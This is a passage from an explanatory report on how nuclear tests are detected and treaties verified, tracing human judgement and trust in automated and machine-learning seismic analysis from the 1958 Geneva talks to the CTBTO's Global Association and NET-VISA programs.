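# Trust and human judgement in the use of AI to detect nuclear tests and verify nuclear treaties

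## How nuclear explosions and undeclared nuclear work are detected, and who judges the evidence

Nuclear verification is the gathering and judging of evidence on whether a state keeps to a treaty about nuclear weapons. Two international bodies in Vienna do much of this work. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) monitors the ground, oceans and air for test explosions. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear plants and material to check that states do not divert them to weapons, a task known as safeguards. Some governments also run their own monitoring agencies. Machine learning, meaning software that derives its rules from past examples, can now find seismic events that older programs miss, sort radiation measurements and review surveillance footage. The verification bodies have adopted it slowly and kept people in charge of the result. Possible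 explanations include distrust of the machines, law, secrecy, money and a shortage of data. Weighing these explanations requires some understanding of what the evidence looks like and who judges it.

The 1996 test-ban treaty (CTBT) prohibits every nuclear explosion, however small. It is not yet in force, so its organisation, the CTBTO, is formally still a preparatory commission. Robert Floyd, the CTBTO's executive secretary, said in a 2026 interview with Elena Chernenko, *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям*, that 188 states had signed the treaty but nine whose ratification it requires had not yet ratified it. The CTBTO's sensor network, the International Monitoring System (IMS), is nonetheless about 90 per cent complete and will have 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries, according to Alaska Native News' *UAF installs final U.S. piece in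 nuclear treaty monitoring system*.

### What each kind of station can show

The IMS uses four technologies, and the treaty text (CTBTO, 2023) sets the size of each network. The seismic network is the largest, with 50 primary stations that send data to Vienna continuously and 120 auxiliary stations that supply data on request.

Seismometers record earthquakes and mining blasts as well as nuclear explosions, and telling them apart is difficult. An underground explosion pushes rock outward in all directions, while an earthquake is a slip along a fault. The explosion sends out strong compressional waves (P-waves), which squeeze and stretch the rock along their direction of travel. The earthquake produces relatively stronger shear waves (S-waves), which shake the rock from side to side, and relatively stronger waves along the Earth's surface. Seismologists compare the strengths of these waves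 to distinguish explosions from earthquakes.

Comparing surface waves with waves through the deep Earth can give a wrong answer or none, and people then have to look for other evidence in the recordings. Scientific American's *Advances in Monitoring Nuclear Weapon Testing* describes examples of both. After mine collapses in Germany in 1989 and in Russia and the United States in 1995, the comparison wrongly pointed to explosions. The recordings began with a trough, where an explosion would have produced a peak, because the ground had first moved inward. In 1997, a magnitude 3.5 shock under the Kara Sea, near Russia's old test site, produced surface waves too weak to measure. Seismologists instead used the ratio of P-waves to S-waves at high frequencies, recorded by stations within about 1,000 miles, and concluded that the shock was an earthquake.

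Sound carries so well under water that hydrophones (underwater microphones) can pick up explosions equivalent to a few kilograms of TNT. Eleven hydroacoustic stations are enough to cover the oceans. In the air, a large blast produces infrasound, sound waves below 20 hertz that are too low for people to hear and travel vast distances. Sixty infrasound stations detect these waves by measuring the tiny pressure changes they cause.

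None of these three wave technologies can show that an explosion was nuclear. A large enough conventional explosion pushes the rock outward in the same way, and the University of Vienna's *Nuclear test in North Korea* (2016) makes this point about seismic recordings. Proof has to come from the fourth network, whose 80 radionuclide stations sample the air for radioactive particles. Forty of them are also meant to measure radioactive noble gases. Nuclear fission produces radioactive xenon, which hardly reacts with anything and so can seep through layers of rock that hold back the other products. CTBTO's *2006 DPRK Announced Nuclear Test* describes noble gases as the only evidence a well-contained underground explosion would leave in the air.

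The gas is hard to use as proof, though, because it may take weeks to escape and reach a station, and the isotope xenon-133 loses half its activity about every five days. Nuclear reactors and factories that make medical isotopes also release xenon. Analysts therefore run weather models backwards from the station to see where the gas could have come from, a technique called atmospheric transport modelling.

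The IMS can also miss very small explosions. Floyd told Chernenko that it can detect an explosion equivalent to 500 tonnes of TNT anywhere in the world, which is half the 1,000 tonnes its designers aimed for and about a thirtieth of the Hiroshima bomb. He expects this threshold to fall further but never to come near zero. To detect smaller explosions, people or software must sort through many more seismic events. About 25 events a day exceed magnitude 4, according to Scientific American, and the number grows roughly tenfold with each unit of magnitude below that.

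### One signal, from station to bulletin

The International Data Centre (IDC), the CTBTO's processing centre in Vienna, does the sorting. North Korea's test of 3 September 2017 is a good example because the CTBTO's *September 2017 DPRK Nuclear Test* (2017) describes each stage.

The explosion went off at 03:30 UTC. As the waves reached each station, software compared the strength of the last few seconds of signal with the background before it and marked a detection where the signal jumped. A single detection means little, since a passing lorry can cause one. The next program used the waves' travel times through the Earth to work out which detections at different stations could have come from the same event. A rule-based program called Global Association has done this since 2001, and a machine-learning program, NET-VISA, now produces a parallel list of events.

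In this case, 36 seismic stations contributed to the first automatic detection, with an estimated magnitude of 5.8. The IDC issued its automatic event lists, SEL1, SEL2 and SEL3, about one, four and six hours after the event, each using more data than the one before. CTBTO's *Waveform data processing and analysis* explains that computers produce these lists without human involvement.

Analysts then review every event in SEL3, because the software sometimes attaches a signal to the wrong event, lists events that never happened or misses real ones. They correct or discard events and add missing ones, and senior analysts check the work of the first-line analysts, according to CTBTO. For the 2017 test, they used data from 41 primary and 90 auxiliary seismic stations, two hydroacoustic stations and one infrasound station. The estimated magnitude rose to 6.1, and the margin of error on the location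 shrank to 6.7 kilometres either way. The result went to member states on 5 September in the Reviewed Event Bulletin (REB), the IDC's list of events after human review.

The automatic system had also found a second, much smaller event at almost the same place eight and a half minutes after the first. CTBTO's analysts judged that it was not an explosion, and by April 2018 the evidence pointed to the collapse of the cavity that the blast had left.

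That case was urgent and drew worldwide attention. The treaty timetable calls for the REB within 48 hours of the end of the day of the event, and in 2013 the analysts worked around the clock and finished well before then. The ordinary workload is less urgent but very large. Ali and Alamneh count 815,005 events in the REB from 2000 to 2024, or about 90 a day.

After the review, a computer carries out event screening, which compares reviewed events with standard criteria and sets aside those that look natural or otherwise non-nuclear. Villagrán, Mialle and Graham, summarizing 25 years of this work, expect it to screen out 32 per cent of events. Another 35 per cent fall below magnitude 3.5 and are not screened, 19 per cent lack sufficient data, and 14 per cent are listed as not screened out. The procedure can classify an event as non-nuclear, but it has no category for "nuclear explosion".

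### The North Korean record

North Korea has carried out six declared tests, the last of the 2,058 nuclear explosions since 1945 counted in Fedchenko's *Nuclear explosions, 1945–2017*. The IMS detected all six, according to CTBTO's *Detecting Nuclear Weapon Test Explosions*. The figures below come mainly from CTBTO's pages on the individual tests, including *2013 DPRK Announced Nuclear Test* (2013), *2016 DPRK Announced Nuclear Test* (2016) and, for September 2016, a first statement by CTBTO (2016) and *Remarks by the Executive Secretary on Announced Nuclear Test* (2016). The first two magnitudes come from a CTBTO release in Scoop's *Initial Findings On The DPRK’s Announced Test* (2009).

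| Test | IMS stations | Magnitude | Area of the location estimate | Radioactive traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 October 2006 | 22 | 4.1 | 880 km² | Xenon-133 in Canada after two weeks |
| 25 May 2009 | 61 | 4.52 | 265 km² | None |
| 12 February 2013 | 96 | 4.9 | 181 km² | Xenon in Japan and Russia after about 55 days |
| 6 January 2016 | 77 | 4.85 | 214 km² | Xenon in Japan after seven weeks, not conclusive |
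| 9 September 2016 | 25 in the first analysis | Close to 5 | No figure in the first statements | No confirmation in CTBTO's summary |
| 3 September 2017 | 134 | 6.1 | 109 km² | None |

The seismic columns show much stronger evidence than the last column. Radioactive gas confirmed only two of the six tests, and the largest explosion left no trace in the air. The evidence for the January 2016 test was inconclusive. De Meutter, Camps and colleagues (2017), in *Assessment of the announced North Korean nuclear test*, modelled the winds and found the xenon detected in Japan compatible with a delayed release from the test site. But the station had detected only one xenon isotope, and without the others nobody could rule out a civilian source, according to *Source localisation and its uncertainty quantification after the third DPRK nuclear test*.

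Of the six North Korean tests, the 2006 one is the best evidence of what the system can detect. *North Korea Nuclear Tests*, on the seismology site core-man, reproduces an estimate of 0.48 kilotons for it, right at the threshold Floyd now gives, and only about 60 per cent of the network was operating at the time. But North Korea announced every test, and the last five took place under a single mountain. A state that wanted to hide a small explosion would behave differently, so six declared tests are little evidence of how well the system would detect a hidden one.

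### Who decides what an event was

It was not the CTBTO's role in any of these cases to declare that a nuclear test had occurred. Under Part I, paragraph 18 of the Protocol to the treaty, States receive the IDC's products without prejudice to "final judgements with regard to the nature of any event", which "remain the responsibility of States Parties". The IDC supplies the data, the location and the measurements. In January 2016 the CTBTO went a little further and stated that the event was a man-made explosion, but it left governments to judge whether the explosion was nuclear. A government may well infer that an explosion was nuclear because it is implausible that anyone would bury a hundred thousand tonnes of conventional explosive under a mountain.

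The same paragraph requires the IDC to apply "automatic processing methods and interactive human analysis" to the raw data. A bulletin with no human review would therefore seem to conflict with the Protocol, however accurate the software. But the text doesn't prescribe any particular program. The procedures belong in an operational manual, which the organization can revise without amending the treaty, and the Protocol calls for the IDC to improve its methods with experience. The law is therefore a poor reason to keep an old program when a better one is available.

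A state that doubts the IDC's methods can ask to see the techniques. It can also have the IDC run the state's own software on the data, and the output counts as that state's product.

Once the treaty is in force, a state that suspects a test can request an on-site inspection, based on IMS data, information from its own lawful monitoring, or both. An Executive Council of 51 member states then has 96 hours to decide. Approval needs at least 30 votes in favour, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. A team of up to 40 inspectors must arrive within six days of the request and may search an area of up to 1,000 square kilometres. A precise location matters most at this stage, and all five areas in the table would have fitted within the limit. For now, the CTBTO can only rehearse inspections. Floyd told Chernenko that about 250 experts from more than 60 countries were practising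 one in Namibia in 2026.

National agencies answer to their own governments. In the United States, the Air Force Technical Applications Center (AFTAC) runs a separate global network. The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) judged American monitoring superior to the CTBTO's, partly because the United States can also use satellites and focus on countries of concern. But it noted that secrecy limits the use of American monitoring in diplomacy. Although AFTAC and the IMS share some stations, the United States does not rely on the CTBTO's screening to decide whether an event was a nuclear explosion.

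The IAEA's secretariat, unlike the IDC, draws its own conclusions about states. It compares what a state declares about its nuclear material with what inspectors count and measure on site, records from cameras and seals, dust wiped from surfaces inside plants, and satellite images. Particles of highly enriched uranium in a plant declared to do only low enrichment, for instance, may point to undeclared work. The secretariat reports its conclusion to the agency's Board of Governors, where member states decide what to do about a suspected breach. A mistake by a program could therefore affect the agency's own conclusion, whereas at the IDC it would enter data that governments go on to interpret.

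### Trust, and whose trust

Trusting a machine means relying on its output without checking everything it did. For example, an analyst trusts a program when they accept the arrival time it marked without opening the recording. Trust is calibrated when people rely on a system as much as its reliability at the task justifies. If a program handles large earthquakes well but small events near a noisy station badly, an analyst with calibrated trust will accept its results for the large earthquakes quickly and spend more time checking the small events.

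Automation bias is the tendency to accept what a machine reports, or fails to report, without enough checking. An analyst might leave a false event in the bulletin because the automatic list included it, or fail to look for a real one because the list omitted it. Experiments have measured this tendency in other kinds of work. The usual safeguard is a human in the loop, meaning that a person must review or approve the output before it takes effect. For example, no event enters the REB until an analyst has examined it. Floyd likewise described artificial intelligence to Chernenko as a tool for analysts to use in picking out a weak signal from the background. Automation bias can weaken human review by making the reviewer less careful.

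People who say that the verification world does not trust AI can mean different things. They may mean an analyst's trust in a tool, which grows or shrinks with daily use and which testing can inform. Or they may mean an institution's trust in its own product. To be willing to send a bulletin to governments that may act on it, the IDC needs procedures it can defend, such as certifying a station before relying on its data and having senior staff check the analysts' work.

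Or they may mean one state's trust in another state's evidence, where accuracy is only part of the problem. Earlier in 2026 the United States accused China of carrying out a secret nuclear test in June 2020. It said the explosion was "decoupled", meaning set off in a way that weakens its seismic signal. China called the charge "entirely unfounded" and an attempt to create a pretext for American testing, as Reuters reported in *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear blast*. On 30 September the United States set off conventional explosives in a tunnel in Nevada to improve its ability to detect decoupled explosions, and it plans to use the data to refine its detection algorithms. Better algorithms may well persuade American analysts, but they seem unlikely to persuade China unless Chinese scientists can examine the data and methods themselves.

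## 1958 to 2000: disputed seismic evidence and the first expert systems

Governments distrusted evidence about nuclear tests long before machine learning produced any of it. In four disputes between 1958 and 1997, experts and officials drew different conclusions from the same recordings. Faulty instruments and immature theory caused some of the disagreement, but so did national interest, secrecy and, in one case, incorrect coordinates.

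### The Geneva experts and the detection threshold

In 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain were considering a ban on all nuclear tests. President Eisenhower wanted scientists to work out first whether anyone could verify compliance. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, thought the question was political, but he agreed to send experts, and they met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August. According to Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, the Soviets saw the talks as a formality on the way to a treaty, while the Americans wanted to find out whether a treaty was feasible.

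Tests in the air and the oceans caused little argument, but the experts had measurements from only one underground explosion, a 1.7-kiloton American test called Rainier, held in Nevada in September 1957. The US Atomic Energy Commission first announced that instruments had detected it no further than 400 kilometres away. After scientists protested, the Commission raised the figure to 3,700 kilometres because of a recording in Alaska. But that recording contained numerous other signals of about the same size within 24 hours, so on its own it was weak evidence that instruments there had detected Rainier.

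The two sides agreed on only one method of telling an explosion from an earthquake, known as first motion. The first wave from an explosion should lift the ground at every distant station, whereas an earthquake should make it drop at some of them. The Western experts pointed out that at most stations anyone could reverse the reading by switching a few wires, so they refused to rely on stations run by the country under suspicion. Their objection concerned the people in charge of the instruments, so better seismology could not have answered it.

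The size of the network depended on how small an explosion it had to identify. The Soviets proposed 100 to 110 control posts. Two American physicists calculated that identifying 90 per cent of events equivalent to one kiloton or more would take about 650 stations. William Penney, who led the British delegation, suggested 160 to 170 posts, which he expected to identify 90 per cent of events at five kilotons. The conference recommended a system based on Penney's plan but did not settle who would decide on inspections. The West wanted every suspicious unidentified event to lead to an inspection, while the Soviets wanted a commission to decide case by case, with a veto for each member.

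The agreement lasted less than five months. In October 1958 the United States carried out the Hardtack II test series, and in January 1959 its negotiators told the Soviets that the Geneva network could reliably identify only explosions of about 20 kilotons or more. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, told Congress that 700 to 3,000 earthquakes a year would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions. The Geneva experts had put the number at 20 to 100. Soviet diplomats refused for months to consider the new data, then sent their seismologists to a second technical meeting in November 1959.

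Much of that meeting was about how to fit a line to a few data points. Barth's *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* reconstructs it from the verbatim records. For one explosion, Blanca, the Americans calculated an average magnitude of 4.8 and the Soviets 5.1. The Soviet seismologist Yuri Riznichenko had left out stations between 1,100 and 2,500 kilometres from the test. Those stations lie in a "shadow zone", where signals arrive weak because a layer deep in the Earth spreads the waves out. Romney insisted on using all the points, and the American statistician John Tukey accused Riznichenko of distorting the numbers.

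The two delegations ended up with different formulas for the magnitude M of an explosion with a yield of Y kilotons:

- United States: M = 3.65 + log Y
- Soviet Union: M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y

The logarithm of 1 is zero, so a one-kiloton explosion had magnitude 3.65 by the American formula and 4.2 by the Soviet one. Small earthquakes are very common, so a difference of about half a unit greatly changes how many are larger than such an explosion. The Americans estimated 25,000 a year, and the Soviets estimated 3,000 in their final report. The 1958 conference had estimated 10,000.

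The Soviet argument about the shadow zone was reasonable, since the zone is a real property of the Earth and including its weak signals did tend to lower the magnitude. Their argument about decoupling was weaker. American physicists argued that an explosion in a large enough underground cavity could produce a signal up to 300 times weaker than normal. Soviet experts replied that a cavity would make no difference or might even strengthen the signal. Small British experiments with TNT and a larger American series in 1960 supported the Americans, although the reduction was less than 300-fold.

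Barth found that every scientist's position matched his nationality. This was true even of Albert Latter and Hans Bethe, who presented the decoupling theory together, although Latter opposed a test ban and Bethe wanted one. Yet Barth found no evidence that the Soviet scientists disbelieved their own arguments, or that Washington had told its delegation to stress disagreement. The experts seem to have honestly resolved the uncertainties in ways that suited their governments.

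In late 1962 the Soviets offered sealed automatic seismic stations, nicknamed "black boxes", to replace both internationally supervised stations and inspections. The Western powers were willing to discuss the boxes but would not give up inspections. Kennedy wanted eight to ten inspections a year on Soviet territory, but Khrushchev would allow two or three. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 avoided the problem by banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground.

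The American estimates were far too pessimistic. Romney had expected 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China that nobody could tell from a five-kiloton explosion. By the early 1970s, Richards and Zavales report, the true number was clearly about zero. But caution was understandable at the time. When the United States set off a three-kiloton device called Gnome about 350 metres underground in New Mexico in 1961, seismologists estimated its depth at about 130 kilometres, which would have made it an earthquake.

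### The flash over the South Atlantic

On 22 September 1979, two optical sensors on an American satellite, Vela 6911, recorded a double flash of light. A nuclear explosion in the air produces a double flash because its shock wave briefly hides the fireball. The signal came from somewhere in a 3,000-mile area that included the South Atlantic, the Indian Ocean, the tip of Africa and part of Antarctica, according to the National Security Archive (2006). Suspicion fell on South Africa and Israel.

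At first most American experts thought it was a test. The CIA consulted a panel of scientists, who found the signal consistent with a nuclear explosion. One of them, the physicist Richard Garwin, wrote that he would bet two to one that it was a nuclear explosion. But Air Force planes found no fallout, seismic records contained nothing useful, and a report of fallout in New Zealand rainwater proved to be a false alarm. The satellite was also ten years old and more than two years past its design life.

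The White House then appointed a second panel, under Jack Ruina of MIT, with Garwin as a member. In 1980 it concluded that the signal was probably not nuclear. The two sensors had given different readings of the second flash's brightness, which the panel found suspicious. It thought it more likely that a small meteoroid had hit the satellite and that the debris had reflected sunlight into the sensors.

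Many people inside the government did not believe the Ruina report. The Naval Research Laboratory analysed underwater sound recordings and traced a signal to the Prince Edward Islands, south-east of South Africa. Jack Varona, a senior official at the Defense Intelligence Agency, called the report a "whitewash, due to political considerations". *New Evidence on 22 September 1979 Vela Event* (Burr and Cohen, 2016) describes one possible consideration, the peace treaty between Egypt and Israel that President Carter had brokered six months before the Vela event. A finding that Israel had tested a bomb could have wrecked the treaty.

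*Revisiting the 1979 VELA Mystery*, by Cohen and Burr, records that the participants were still arguing about this at a reunion in 2019. Richard Muller, who had served on the panel, took the suggestion of political pressure as an insult. Alden Mullins, an analyst at a US weapons laboratory, remembered asking Ruina in 1985 why the panel had not given each explanation a probability, so that they added up to one. Ruina had answered that his job was to see whether there was any explanation other than a nuclear explosion. Muller objected that Ruina was not speaking for the rest of the panel. If Mullins's memory is right, though, part of the dispute arose because a panel looking for a possible alternative can find one without showing that it is more likely than a nuclear explosion.

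Later work has favoured a nuclear test as the explanation. Wright and De Geer (2017), in *The 22 September 1979 Vela Incident*, point out that solar panels covered most of the satellite's surface, so a collision would have thrown much of the debris away from the sensors' field of view. They also note that the sensors had disagreed in a similar way during every confirmed explosion the Vela satellites detected, although the disagreement began later in those signals. Burr and Cohen also favour a test. John Deutch, who was under-secretary of energy at the time, still thought in 2019 that no test had taken place.

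The US government never reached a common view. The published evidence now makes a test look more probable than a meteoroid, but outsiders have not had access to some of the most important material. For example, the Navy's study of the underwater sounds was still secret when Burr and Cohen wrote in 2016.

### How large were the Soviet explosions?

The dispute of the 1980s was about the size of Soviet underground tests in Kazakhstan, not whether they had happened. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union had signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. American officials later charged that the Soviets had probably exceeded the limit. They based this charge on seismic magnitudes, which they had to convert into yields.

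The conversion uses the same kind of formula as in 1959:

m = a + b log Y

Here *a* is the magnitude of a one-kiloton explosion and *b* is the amount by which magnitude rises when the yield grows tenfold. Neither number is the same everywhere. The rock around the bomb affects how much of the energy turns into seismic waves, and the rock along the way affects how much the waves weaken before they reach a station. Richards and Zavales quote these later results for a typical underground explosion at each country's main test site:

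- Nevada: m = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y
- Semipalatinsk, Kazakhstan: m = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y

Suppose the Soviets set off exactly 150 kilotons at Semipalatinsk. The logarithm of 150 is 2.18, so the magnitude is 4.45 + 0.75 × 2.18, or about 6.08. An American analyst who assumes that Kazakhstan behaves like Nevada turns the Nevada formula round to get the yield:

log Y = (6.08 − 3.92) ÷ 0.81 = 2.67, so Y ≈ 470 kilotons

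A test that complied with the treaty now looks like a violation by a factor of three. The same explosion in Nevada would have had a magnitude of about 5.68, so the whole error comes from a regional bias of 0.4 units. Smaller biases also matter, as the same arithmetic shows:

| Bias the analyst ignores | Apparent yield of a 150-kiloton explosion |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 200 kilotons |
| 0.2 | about 265 kilotons |
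| 0.3 | about 350 kilotons |
| 0.4 | about 470 kilotons |

More stations or more careful measurement of magnitude would not have corrected the yield estimate, because the analyst had calibrated the formula in the wrong place. A program that learned from Nevada explosions would have made the same error.

Hints of the bias had reached Washington early. In March 1960 the Soviets fired 660 tons of TNT underground in Kirgizia, and the United States received a report that the waves were as strong as those from a five-kiloton explosion under the conditions of the Rainier test. Latter refused to accept the claim because the Soviets had given no details to confirm it. Gnome then produced stronger signals than a larger explosion in Nevada had. By the 1970s researchers had results pointing to a bias between the Soviet and American test sites. According to Richards and Kim (1997), it still took more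 than ten years of wrangling to change the government's procedures.

The United States and the Soviet Union eventually settled the dispute through cooperation, and in 1988 each measured an explosion at the other's test site. The National Academy of Sciences' *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2002) credits close cooperation under the threshold treaty with giving both sides a shared understanding of how magnitude related to yield. Documents that Russia later released supported that understanding.

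At the Geneva talks in 1960, the United States proposed to ban underground tests above magnitude 4.75. The Soviets accepted the threshold but not the American terms for inspections. American experts believed that 4.75 corresponded to about 19 kilotons, using a formula that Richards and Zavales reconstruct as 3.9 + ⅔ log Y. (Barth gives the different formula quoted above.) The later formulas give about 10 kilotons for Nevada and 2.5 for Semipalatinsk. Because of the bias, the proposal would have restricted Soviet testing far more than American testing, though neither side seems to have realised this.

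### The Kara Sea, August 1997

In the last of the four disputes, American officials circulated a wrong location although they had access to an accurate one. By 1997 countries had signed the comprehensive ban, and a prototype of the International Data Centre was running in Arlington, Virginia. On 16 August its computers detected the small shock near Novaya Zemlya, the Arctic island where Russia has its test site, and located it under the Kara Sea within about an hour. The nearest station in the treaty network, an array in northern Norway, was out of service for repairs at the time.

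*U.S. Officials Acted Hastily In Nuclear Test Accusation* (Smith, 1997) reports that American satellites had photographed Russian technicians lowering equipment into holes at the test site, with cables leading to nearby buildings. One intelligence analyst thought the activity looked just like preparations for a test. An interagency committee chaired by the CIA rejected the readings from stations in Russia and Sweden on the grounds that nobody had calibrated them properly. It decided that the event was probably at sea but could have been at the test site.

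The alert sent to policymakers on 18 August left out this uncertainty. It placed the event definitely at the test site and mistakenly gave the coordinates of an earlier Russian nuclear test. The US government summoned the Russian ambassador and later said publicly that the event had "explosive characteristics". Russia's atomic energy minister replied that it was "an ordinary earthquake" (Jamestown Foundation, *Moscow Denies Nuclear Test*, 1997).

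Seismologists outside the US government soon contradicted the alert. Norwegian scientists told the Pentagon on 21 August that the event was offshore, and British government scientists reported in September that it resembled an earthquake in the same sea in 1986. Richards and Kim obtained recordings from KEV, a research station in Finland that did not belong to the treaty network. KEV had also recorded Soviet nuclear explosions on Novaya Zemlya, which had a higher ratio of P-waves to S-waves than the new event. The S-waves also lagged behind the P-waves by about eight seconds more than for an explosion at the test site. This lag grows with distance because S-waves travel more slowly, so it was enough on its own to rule out the site.

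There was less agreement about what the event was. Richards and Kim thought it was clearly an earthquake. NORSAR's *The seismic event near Novaya Zemlya on 16 August 1997* (1997), from the Norwegian institute that had analysed the event for its government, says the location was certainly in the Kara Sea but the comparison of P- and S-waves was inconclusive. Its four seismologists thought the offshore position suggested an earthquake but drew no firmer conclusion. They also recall that the first analysis at the centre in Arlington had not ruled out a location on land or an explosion-like signal, whereas Smith writes that the centre placed the event at sea from the outset.

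The CIA's *Review of Activity and Events Related to Russian Nuclear Test Site*, released on 4 November 1997, concluded that the event "was not nuclear" and almost certainly had nothing to do with the activity at the test site, but left open whether it was an explosion or an earthquake. That question hardly mattered to the accusation against Russia. Richards and Kim argued that a nuclear test beneath 400 metres of water was not credible without underwater sound, radioactivity or signs of a huge drilling operation, and Smith's sources said the CIA had found none of these.

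The automatic location was within a few tens of kilometres of NORSAR's best estimate, and people made the serious errors in the steps that followed. One event does not show that the computers deserved more trust than the analysts, and Richards and Kim caution that automatic locations are not always reliable. The automatic system also missed a useful clue, a magnitude 2.6 aftershock about four hours later that was too weak to meet the centre's definition of an event. NORSAR's seismologists found it by checking recordings from Spitsbergen by eye.

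### Rules, neural networks and the prototype data centre

The software in Arlington grew out of earlier attempts to put seismologists' working knowledge into a program. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded the best known of these, the Intelligent Monitoring System of about 1990. This was a computer system, unlike the later International Monitoring System, a network of sensors with the same initials. It first used data from two seismic arrays in Norway. An array is a group of sensors spread over several square kilometres, and the order in which a wave reaches them shows which direction it came from.

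The program's signal-processing software first marked each detection and measured properties such as its strength, direction and speed. An expert system then applied rules that seismologists had written down. A simple rule would be that if a fast wave arrives from the east and a slower one follows from the same direction, they are probably the P- and S-waves of one event, and the time between them gives its distance. Other rules covered what the seismologists knew about particular areas. The program proposed a location and a type of event, such as an earthquake or a mine blast, and an analyst checked the proposal on a screen. The program also compared the analyst's corrections with its own solution so that the developers could find the rules that analysts repeatedly overruled.

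Around the same time, researchers trained small neural networks to separate explosions from earthquakes, using measurements such as the strength of different waves at different frequencies. A neural network combines its inputs through many adjustable weights. During training, a computer changes the weights until the output matches examples that people have already labelled. This meant that researchers didn't have to write the rule themselves, but the resulting rule was in a form nobody could read. An analyst who disagreed with the answer therefore had less information to check it with than an expert system provided.

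The accuracy of such a network on its test examples is also a poor guide to its accuracy elsewhere. It needs recordings of both explosions and earthquakes from the same region, preferably from the same stations. Nevada had plenty of both. Many nuclear explosions had taken place near Novaya Zemlya, but NORSAR knew of only one confirmed earthquake there before 1997, and very few of the treaty's stations had been operating at the time of the explosions. The National Academy of Sciences notes that the most effective comparison of regional waves can differ between regions. High accuracy in Nevada would therefore have been weak evidence of accuracy in the Kara Sea, where the Americans needed an answer.

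Each day the prototype centre first had to group detections into events, a task called association. From January 1995 it received data from a network about the size of the treaty's primary seismic network, with tens of thousands of detections a day, and waves from different events overlapped. In 2002 the National Academy still considered association the hardest software problem at the Vienna centre. At the prototype, 40 per cent or more of a day's detections typically remained unassociated, mostly because they came from events too small for three stations to record.

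The centre kept the Intelligent Monitoring System's basic arrangement, in which a program produces a draft list of events and analysts correct it. In its first five years it published about 100,000 reviewed events, roughly 50 a day. It stopped using the program to identify the type of event, because the treaty leaves that judgement to governments. It tried event screening instead, and in early trials a cautious limit on the ratio between two regional waves screened out more than 60 per cent of events of magnitude 3.5 and above. This ratio is cruder than a neural network, but a sceptical government can recalculate it from the recordings.

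Researchers needed the recordings to recalculate a result, and access was still uneven in 1997. The director of the prototype centre had planned to present its analysis of the Kara Sea event at a scientific meeting that September, but the Defense Department withdrew permission. Many researchers could not get the treaty network's data on the event and relied on stations such as KEV. Researchers could also use open records to test a government's claim to have carried out an explosion. When India announced two very small tests on 13 May 1998, seismologists found no trace of them at stations that had recorded its larger test two days before, so any signal must have been at least 500 times smaller than the one from that test.

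During the prototype years, anyone could read the daily Reviewed Event Bulletin on the centre's website. When the work moved to Vienna in February 2000, the new centre gave the bulletin and the underlying data to national data centres and restricted further distribution. The National Academy argued that a wider community of users would greatly improve the centre's work in the long run, and the United States and many other countries wanted the data to be open without delay. Outside seismologists could still use their own stations to challenge a mistake like the one of August 1997, but they could no longer freely consult the bulletin, which had placed that event at sea.

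## 2001 to 2013: from hand-written rules to a probabilistic model of seismic events

The International Data Centre (IDC) has used a program called Global Association (GA) to group detections into events since 2001. By 2009 the CTBTO was asking computer scientists whether they could build a better one. Their program, NET-VISA, replaced most of GA's hand-written rules with probabilities learned from past bulletins.

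### Many detections, few events

In one week of March 2009, about 120 seismic stations produced roughly 120,000 detections, and the analysts' final list contained 832 events. Arora, Russell and Sudderth estimate in *NET-VISA* (2013) that as many as 90 per cent of detections are false. Many come from noise near the station, and others from the coda, the long tail of shaking after a wave arrives, in which the software often marks later peaks as new signals. Travel times are also uncertain, because nobody knows the exact speed of the waves along every path through the Earth.

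Even a little noise can produce many false events. LeBras (2000), in *Multi-Sensor Data Fusion Project Final Report*, simulated 15 days of underwater-sound detections that contained ten real events. Without noise, the association software found all ten and reported nothing else. With an average of two random detections a day, it missed one real event and reported 16 false ones. With eight a day, it missed three and reported 219 false ones. Three unrelated detections can look like an event if their times fit a common source, and the number of possible groups of three grows roughly with the cube of the number of detections. When LeBras added the direction of each signal, with an uncertainty of 12 degrees, the 219 false events fell to eight.

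### How Global Association works

GA starts with a grid of points covering the Earth. For each point, it calculates when waves from an event there would reach each station and collects the detections that fit. Heck (2020), in *Geophysical Monitoring System (GMS) Global Associator (GA)*, describes the American version as building all possible events and gradually filtering them down to the best. The American and Vienna systems have diverged but still share many algorithms, according to Sandia National Laboratories (2020).

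To filter the candidate events, GA first checks whether each one's timing errors are acceptably small, removes near-duplicates and calculates a more exact location. It then resolves conflicts between the remaining candidates. For example, detections A, B and C may fit an event near Tonga, while A, B and D fit one near Fiji a minute later. Each detection can belong to only one event, so GA has to keep one candidate and drop the other. Engineers control these choices through many settings, which take a long time to tune.

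Some of the rules discard useful evidence. GA locates an event by minimizing the difference between predicted and observed arrival times at the stations that detected it. It does not use stations that detected nothing, although a missing signal at a sensitive station nearby is a good reason to doubt the event happened. GA also accepts a regional S-wave only if the same station detected the matching P-wave. This is usually sensible, but noise can hide the P-wave and leave the S-wave visible.

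Arora and colleagues report that GA's final list, SEL3, missed nearly a third of the events in the magnitude range of interest, and that about half of the events on it were spurious. Analysts had to correct these errors, reassemble large earthquakes that GA had split into several events, and separate events that it had merged. They saved every event they judged to be real to the Late Event Bulletin (LEB). The Reviewed Event Bulletin (REB) contains only the LEB events that meet stricter rules, most importantly that at least three primary stations detected the event.

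One option was to improve GA itself. Kvaerna, Ringdal and Given (2011), in *Application of Detection Probabilities in the IDC Global Phase Association Process*, began adding signal strength and each station's chance of detecting an event to it, and called their first results promising. So the CTBTO did not strictly need a new program to use missing signals.

### The CTBTO turns to outside researchers

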